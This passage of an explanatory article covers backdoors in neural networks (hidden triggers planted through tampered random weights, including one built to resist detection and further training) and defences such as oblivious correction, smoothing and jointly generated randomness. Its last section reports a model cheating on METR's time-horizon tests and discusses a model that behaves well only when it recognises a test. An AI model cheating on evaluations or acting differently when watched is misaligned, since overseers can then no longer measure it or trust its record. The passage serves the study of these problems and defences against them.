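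In both cases, the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that the computation was correct would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered the random draws.

The Fourier construction has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the network, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

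Their own backdoor works in deeper networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes stay fairly small and large changes stay fairly large.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The trainer draws the first layer's weight matrix together with a secret vector z that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding z to an input then hardly changes the output, even if the two inputs are far apart. For example, the trainer could make an image-comparison system treat two different pictures as nearly the same. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without z can efficiently find such pairs with outputs nearly as close.

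Honest random matrices also contain such vectors, but nobody knows where they are. The tampering leaves almost no trace because the main difference is what the trainer knows. Similarly, an agent's moves in matching pennies still look random if it tosses a fair coin and tells its opponent the result in advance. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector can raise the detection rate above the false alarm rate by at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By this estimate, compressing the input to a hundredth of its size gives a limit of about ten percentage points, so near-perfect concealment requires very strong compression.

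None of these results shows that today's large language models contain undetectable backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to a class of language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use. In that construction, even the models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated programs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

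A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison and builds on a technique from the 1980s.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, spread at random. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 6, the first two answers are 9 and 8, and their sum is 17, which is 7 modulo 10, the correct answer. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this 1,000 times with new values of u and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to less than 0.1%.

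The same idea can disable a trigger because the defender never gives the model the input the attacker chose. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can calculate that answer from the model's answers to several random inputs. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so it is very unlikely to carry the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove such results when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees.

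These proofs assume nothing about the model's internals, but they require the task to have the right structure. A loan decision or a chatbot's reply may not have it, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. In related work, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu let the attacker choose the task but not the input, and found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

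Smoothing, another remedy, has clearer limits. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse this method, in which the defender averages the model's answers over copies of the input with slight random noise added. This neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the added noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or can corrupt the model's answers for every input near the chosen one. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

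Further training may not help either. The same paper shows how to add one layer to any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes the network. The signature backdoor can therefore survive further training. It is an open question whether the backdoors in random weights can too.

The surest defence against tampered random numbers is to stop the trainer from choosing them. The customer can supply the numbers, or several parties can generate them with a joint coin toss, as in Biswas and Cormode's protocol. This would also block the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the first layer. But the customer must then specify the training algorithm and verify that the trainer followed it, which is difficult for a customer who is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

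### When the model interferes with the test

A model can also make a test unreliable by cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

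How an evaluator counts cheating can change the result. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task, a model succeeds honestly 40 times, fails honestly 40 times and cheats 20 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 60% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the choice, the task is longer than the model's 50% time horizon, equal to it or shorter than it.

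Running the test more times would make each of these rates more precise but not bring them closer together. To choose between them, the evaluator would need to know how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Any cheating the evaluator misses counts as honest success under all three rules.

A clean safety record has the same weakness. A model that could recognise tests and behaved well only during them would pass all 10,000, and the rule of three would bound only its failure rate on inputs it classifies as tests.
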